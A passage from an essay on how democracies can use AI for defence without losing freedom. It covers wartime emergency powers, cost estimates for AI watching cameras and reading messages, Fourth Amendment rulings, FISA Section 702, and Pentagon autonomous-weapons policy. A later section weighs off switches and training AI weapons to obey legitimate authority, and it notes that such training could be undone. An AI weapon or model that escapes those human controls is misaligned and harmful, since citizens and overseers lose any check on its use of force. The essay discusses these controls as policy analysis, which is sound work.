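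Courts were fastest when the injured party was rich and the president had acted without Congress. The steel companies' lawyers included John W. Davis, a former presidential candidate. Anthropic, which could afford to sue, resembles the steel companies. The machinist waited more than four years after his indictment, and Fred Korematsu lost. Congress was slower to limit surveillance. The Supreme Court's 1972 ruling covered only domestic cases, and Congress took another six years to require a court's approval for wiretapping suspected foreign agents.

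These powers did not end when the emergencies did. The Korean War was still going on when Truman lost the steel seizure case, and the Cold War outlasted the FBI programmes by almost twenty years. The internment camps stayed in use long after officials had stopped believing in the danger.

Officials seldom refused to take part. The Church Committee observed that the illegal programmes depended, under successive administrations, on "the cooperation or tacit approval of people at all levels". In 2004, though, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over a related programme that collected internet records. President George W. Bush suspended it, but it resumed within months with the special court's approval.

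### Liberties restored and enlarged

On a more hopeful reading of American history, the country has repeatedly broken its own rules in emergencies and then restored them, sometimes in a stronger form. In 1866, after the Civil War, the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were working. In 1946 it struck down wartime martial law in Hawaii. According to the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, *Korematsu* never became a useful precedent for racial discrimination, and in 1954 the justices applied equal protection to the federal government as well as the states. Wars have also expanded rights directly. President Woodrow Wilson urged Congress to give women the vote as a war measure in 1918, and the constitutional amendment followed within two years.

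Britain is another good example. Jackson said it fought both world wars under "a sort of temporary dictatorship", but Parliament had created the wartime powers, supervised the ministers who used them and could dismiss those ministers.

Much of this is right. Americans had more legal protection against their government in 1978 than in 1942, despite three decades of rivalry with a nuclear-armed dictatorship. This history is strong evidence against the view that Hegseth's 27-day boycott of Anthropic set America on a course towards the Chinese system, since the government did much worse to Japanese Americans without the country becoming a dictatorship.

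But the rulings of 1866 and 1946 came after the wars were won, too late for many of the people they would have helped. The hopeful examples also come from countries whose institutions survived. Jackson's other example was Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend individual rights without parliament's consent. German governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years. Then Hitler persuaded the president to suspend all the rights at once, and the Nazi state never restored them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

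### Which of these would work in an AI race?

Courts would still be effective against measures that the victim can see. A company knows when the government bans it, and in 2026 two courts examined Anthropic's case within months. But someone whose messages an AI system had read and flagged would usually not know there was anything to challenge.

Secret measures carried out by AI would come to light less often, because every exposure so far has depended on people. CIA staff opened, photographed and indexed the 250,000 letters themselves. A language model could read as many in hours with a few engineers in charge, leaving fewer people who might object or call a journalist. Detailed computer logs could help an investigator more than an official's memory, but only if the investigator knows to ask for them.

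In 1941, Lasswell thought rulers would have to care about morale because "it is easy to throw sand in the gears of the modern assembly line". He also predicted that unskilled workers would get less consideration as machines reduced their value in production and war. The steelworkers of 1952 got most of what they wanted because nobody could make steel without them. If AI can do the work of soldiers, analysts and programmers, those groups would lose the same bargaining power. Amodei's fear about enforcers is the extreme case of that loss.

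This loss is smaller than it seems, since most of the people who could have refused in the past did not. The few who did were still important. Without Snowden, the phone-records programme might have continued for years. Machines might also refuse, as Claude does with some tasks, but the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic gives suppliers a reason to sell models that refuse less.

An AI race would not end with a peace treaty, but the phone-records case suggests that expiry dates could partly substitute for one. The law behind the phone-records programme was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to vote on it that summer even though the threat of terrorism had not ended. In 2001, members of Congress had insisted on expiry dates because they distrusted the powers they were granting.

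## How can a democracy use AI for defence and stay free?

Past American surveillance programmes needed many people to run them, and a few of those people objected to the programmes or disclosed them. No agency has ever had the staff to watch every camera and read every message, but Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to remove that limit. In a March 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated what it would cost to have a model do this work.

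### The price of watching everyone

Patel assumed that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each of them every ten seconds. A frame comes to about 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process data, and he put the price of a fairly good open-weight model at 10 cents per million tokens. The calculation has four steps:

- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames.
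- At 1,000 tokens a frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens per camera.
- At 10 cents per million tokens, each camera costs $315 a year.
- For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion.

Patel rounds this to $30 billion and assumes that a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year. Epoch AI's estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year.

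The cost of an ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the full Epoch study, reports that the cost drops by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later, or about 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

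| Yearly price fall | Cost in 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $31.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $190 million | $1.1 million |
| 10-fold (Patel) | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 4.7-fold | $31.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $65 million |
| 3.2-fold | $31.5 billion | $9.8 billion | $3.1 billion | $300 million |

Cheap models can already describe a street scene, so one of the slower rates is probably more accurate. None of these studies tested models on camera footage. But even at the slowest rate, the cost in 2030 is small for a national government.

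Patel counts only the cost of looking at the images. The government would also need access to the footage, and many cameras belong to shops, landlords and householders. It would have to move and store the video, pay for the notes the model writes, and recognise the same person on different cameras. The cameras would supply 864 billion frames a day, so a model that raised a false alarm once in a million frames would raise 864,000 a day. That many false alarms would make the system nearly useless to a police force that cared about accuracy, but would be less of an obstacle to one like the Xinjiang police, who treated heavy electricity use as a warning sign.

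But a government doesn't need to watch every camera. Watching a million of them, chosen for their closeness to places of worship, party offices and the usual routes of marches, would cost $315 million a year at Patel's price. Reading messages would cost even less. If each of about 270 million American adults sends and receives 10,000 tokens of messages a day, or roughly 7,500 words, a model could read all of them for a year for about $100 million. The cost of surveillance already does little to protect people's messages, and in a few years it will do little to protect their movements in public.

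### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that the police need a warrant from a judge. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose this protection for information they hand to a company, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. The court ruled in 1976 that the police could obtain a customer's cheques and deposit slips from a bank, and in 1979 that they could obtain a phone company's record of the numbers someone had dialled. Patel took the doctrine to mean that Americans have no constitutional protection for anything they share with a bank, a phone company or an email provider.

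That was already too broad when he wrote it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from the phone company. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google hand over data on the phones within 150 metres of a credit union. Google's records could locate a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of this data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to share it.

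Six of the nine justices ruled against the government. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". An agency would now normally need a warrant to force a company to hand over records of everyone's movements, even over a short period. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) think the same reasoning protects other digital records if they are sensitive and the user did not really want the company to see or use them. Emails and photographs would probably pass that test.

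The ruling offers much less protection against Patel's cameras. Part of Kagan's reason for distinguishing a 1983 case, in which police had followed a car with a radio beeper, was that a car on a public road is in plain view. Laperruque and Ringrose list methods whose legal status is still unsettled, including licence-plate readers, drones and face recognition at a protest. They argue that it would be illogical to require a warrant to track people inside a church but not to track everyone who walks in and out. This is a good argument, but a judge who wanted to allow such tracking could cite Kagan's words about public roads. Amodei sees a similar gap for sound. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could then work out most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

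The government can also buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, which data brokers resell. In March the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the bureau buys commercially available information and that this had produced "some valuable intelligence", according to MyPrivacy.blog. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, finds that such purchases break no existing statute, and quotes an official view that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant for them. As Criminal Legal News (2026) points out, the government compelled companies to hand over records in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, so neither case settles whether buying the same records is a search.

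Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that it should matter whether the government paid for the data. But they don't expect the courts to settle the question soon, because agencies buy the data in secret and people can't challenge purchases they don't know about. Chatrie knew about the warrant in his case, and his challenge is still going on seven years later.

### A law that expired and kept working

Foreign-intelligence surveillance has separate rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies can collect that message too, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant.

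Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. A special court approves the collection for a year at a time, and the law allows it to continue until the latest approval runs out, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives that date as 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected. In 2015 an expiry date made Congress vote on the phone-records programme, but Congress has much less reason to decide this time because agencies can keep collecting for nine months after the law expired.

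In April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029. The bill would make FBI lawyers approve searches for Americans' information, have the intelligence director's office review those searches every month, and punish people who knowingly broke the rules. All these checks would come from inside the executive branch. Opponents want a judge to approve the searches. The Senate refused to take up the House bill in June, and in late November supporters were still trying to add renewal to the annual defence bill.

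The FBI's director says the bureau's searches are more than 99 per cent compliant with the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a secret ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without recording this as a search. The article argues for reform, and few details of the ruling are public. If its account is right, the 99 per cent figure covers only the searches that officials recorded.

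AI would make this problem worse. Typing a person's name into a database is clearly a search, but a model that reads every stored message and reports anything suspicious may never be given a name. A rule that required a warrant for each "search" could therefore miss the most complete form of surveillance. Congress would do better to require a warrant whenever a government official or automated system picks out an American's messages for attention.

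### How Amodei's rule sorts the tools

To avoid such dangers, Amodei proposes using AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this rule to the four tools that he fears a dictator could use to replace human enforcers. He considers mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent them. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice because democracies also need them to defend themselves, but only with great caution.

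The rule depends on which resemblances to China count. China has satellites, drones and a power of conscription, but an American satellite doesn't make the United States less free. The resemblances that matter are to the party-state's methods of control, such as watching citizens for disloyalty without an independent check. On this reading, a democracy may use a model to study Chinese naval movements but not to list Americans who dislike the president. It may also use one to look for a murder suspect on street cameras if a judge has approved the search.

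Even then, the rule doesn't cover one of Amodei's own worries. China's rulers still need soldiers to obey them. If the United States built an army of drones that a handful of people could command, it would not resemble China or any other existing country, and it might be more dangerous to its own citizens than any of them. Amodei addresses this with a separate concern about too few "fingers on the button". The number of people who would have to cooperate before a weapon could harm the country's own citizens is a better test than resemblance to a rival.

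The rule also gives little protection to people abroad, since Amodei forbids only domestic mass surveillance. Section 702 allows an agency to target a Danish nurse who uses an American email service if it decides that her messages have intelligence value. Such weak protection may be tolerable when the targets are an enemy's officials. It is harder to defend in a strategy meant to protect all free societies, because many of the people the United States could watch live in them.

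### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last substantially rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version does not ban fully autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt from review, including human-supervised ones that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for people to handle one by one.

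This review procedure is serious but gives the public limited protection. "Appropriate" can mean that a person approves every shot or that a person switches on a system for a week. The procedure is also internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Hegseth wants to move faster. On 5 December 2026 he called on Congress to fund "autonomy and drone dominance" and help American companies leap ahead in superintelligence "or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, although support for it in the defence bill looks tenuous.

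In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for the police as well as the army. Elsewhere, the weapons and the systems that coordinate them would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority.

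Training is the weaker of these safeguards, because a government that wanted an obedient weapon could retrain the AI. An off switch is more promising, but an enemy might find a way to trigger it during a battle. Judges are also slow. Even Anthropic and the steel companies waited weeks for a ruling, and a president using drones against opponents might need only a night. At home, it would be safer to keep the weapons off unless Congress or a court turned them on.

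### Companies or lawmakers

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" leaves the limits on AI use to the law. *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026), by a law professor, argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful and that today's autonomous weapons would probably break international law. The Pentagon's clause therefore arguably excluded both uses before Anthropic asked for its bans, which makes it puzzling that the two sides fought over them.

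An AI contract would bind officials more tightly if it named particular acts, such as analysing Americans' location records without a warrant, than if it only banned "mass surveillance", which has no agreed definition. Officials could buy the locations of a million Americans, have a model analyse them and maintain that they had broken no law. Patel says that no government will call its own conduct mass surveillance. The same problem weakens the terms OpenAI accepted, which let the Pentagon define the phrase.

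| Limit | Who interprets it | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | The Pentagon, unless a court steps in | Analysis of bought data and public camera footage |
| OpenAI's terms | Mainly the Pentagon | Whatever officials do not count as mass surveillance |
| Anthropic's two bans | Both parties, and a court if they disagree | The same uses with another company's model |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Autonomous weapons that senior officials approve |
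| A law requiring warrants for bought data | Judges | Surveillance in public places without bought data |

Anthropic's bans were the strictest of the contract terms, and the Pentagon got round them by changing supplier. Patel thinks the government would get round such bans even if every leading company refused to drop them. He expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, and an agency can run such a model on its own computers without anyone's permission. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so a refusal by the leading laboratories would delay a determined government by less than a year. Refusing may still be worthwhile, because the public learns what the government has asked for. Few people outside Washington would have heard of "any lawful use" if Anthropic had quietly signed.

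Patel concludes that only laws and shared norms can protect freedom, and Amodei, whose company's red lines Patel praises, largely agrees. In June he wrote that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to governments or companies. Besides the rules on weapons, he wants Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulator's penalty, the right to use AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

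The right to equal AI is the most original of these ideas. It would help a small business facing an agency whose model could read every invoice the business had ever issued. It would also create customers for companies such as Anthropic. If the government kept the best model for itself on security grounds, it would have to use a weaker one in these disputes or give the other side's lawyers access to the best one. But the right would do nothing for people whom the government watched but never charged, because they would not know they needed advice.

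Several bills in Congress would address part of this problem. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which members of both parties introduced in March 2026, would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' information from data brokers. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act has a similar aim. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has proposed the Surveillance Accountability Act, which would require federal law enforcement to have probable cause to see Americans' private digital data. That bill had been in a House committee since 23 April when Banner and Backbone published *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* in November.

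More than two dozen civil liberties groups asked congressional leaders that month to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, partly because AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports their claim that officials have used Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups want a real debate on warrants, and they may get one next year. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will lead the House Intelligence Committee, would rather renew Section 702 now, but he expects a "very different" version if the new Congress has to write it.

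A statute has two advantages over a contract, even though lawmakers are slow and a majority can vote for surveillance. It applies whichever model an agency uses, including one the agency runs itself, and voters can remove the lawmakers who wrote it. A company's refusal protects the public only while the company is willing to lose money and the government has no good substitute.

Amodei also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, denies them to adversaries and defends its members. Countries could join only if they rejected using AI for repression and had safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. American agencies can still buy Americans' data in bulk, so the United States, which would presumably lead the coalition, does not yet meet its standard.

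### If the rival shows no restraint

Supporters of fewer limits can reply that China will accept no limits, or none that anyone can check. It therefore matters how much a democracy gives up by limiting itself, and that differs greatly between the tools.

Limiting surveillance of Americans would do little to weaken the United States in its contest with China, because lists of American dissidents don't help to defend Taiwan. It could slow the search for foreign spies, since warrants take time. The FBI's director says that bought data has been useful, though he gave no example in the exchange that MyPrivacy.blog quotes. The best independent evidence on a mass programme, the federal board's review of the phone records, suggests that the programme was of little use. A ban on autonomous weapons at home would be even less of a handicap, because it could easily include an exception for an invasion.

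AI strategic advice is harder to judge. A general who refused to use it might lose to one who did, but outsiders can't tell whether a president has asked a model how to win a war or how to stay in power. Keeping a permanent record of the questions, open to a few members of Congress from both parties, would barely slow the armed forces. The record would work as a safeguard only if officials could not use a model outside this system.

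A democracy that restrains its use of autonomous weapons abroad could lose a battle. Suppose that 1,000 attacking drones approach a base, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. One officer would take 83 minutes, and 20 officers would take about four. Drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour cover almost seven kilometres in that time, so a rule requiring approval for every shot might lose the base. An officer could instead authorise the defences to shoot down anything that entered a marked area during the next ten minutes. A human would still have decided where, when and against what to use force, and the targets would be machines.

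Attacks on people are a harder case. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must either choose its own target or abandon the attack. If China used such drones around Taiwan and the United States did not, American and Taiwanese forces could be at a real disadvantage. Anthropic's objection to such weapons was about Claude's reliability, so on this point it and the Pentagon disagree mainly about when the technology will be ready and who should decide that.

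A democracy could allow such weapons in a war overseas, forbid them at home and make the permission expire unless Congress renewed it. The experience with Section 702 suggests that use of the weapons should also end on the day the permission expires, with no court approval or unfinished order allowing it to continue for another nine months.
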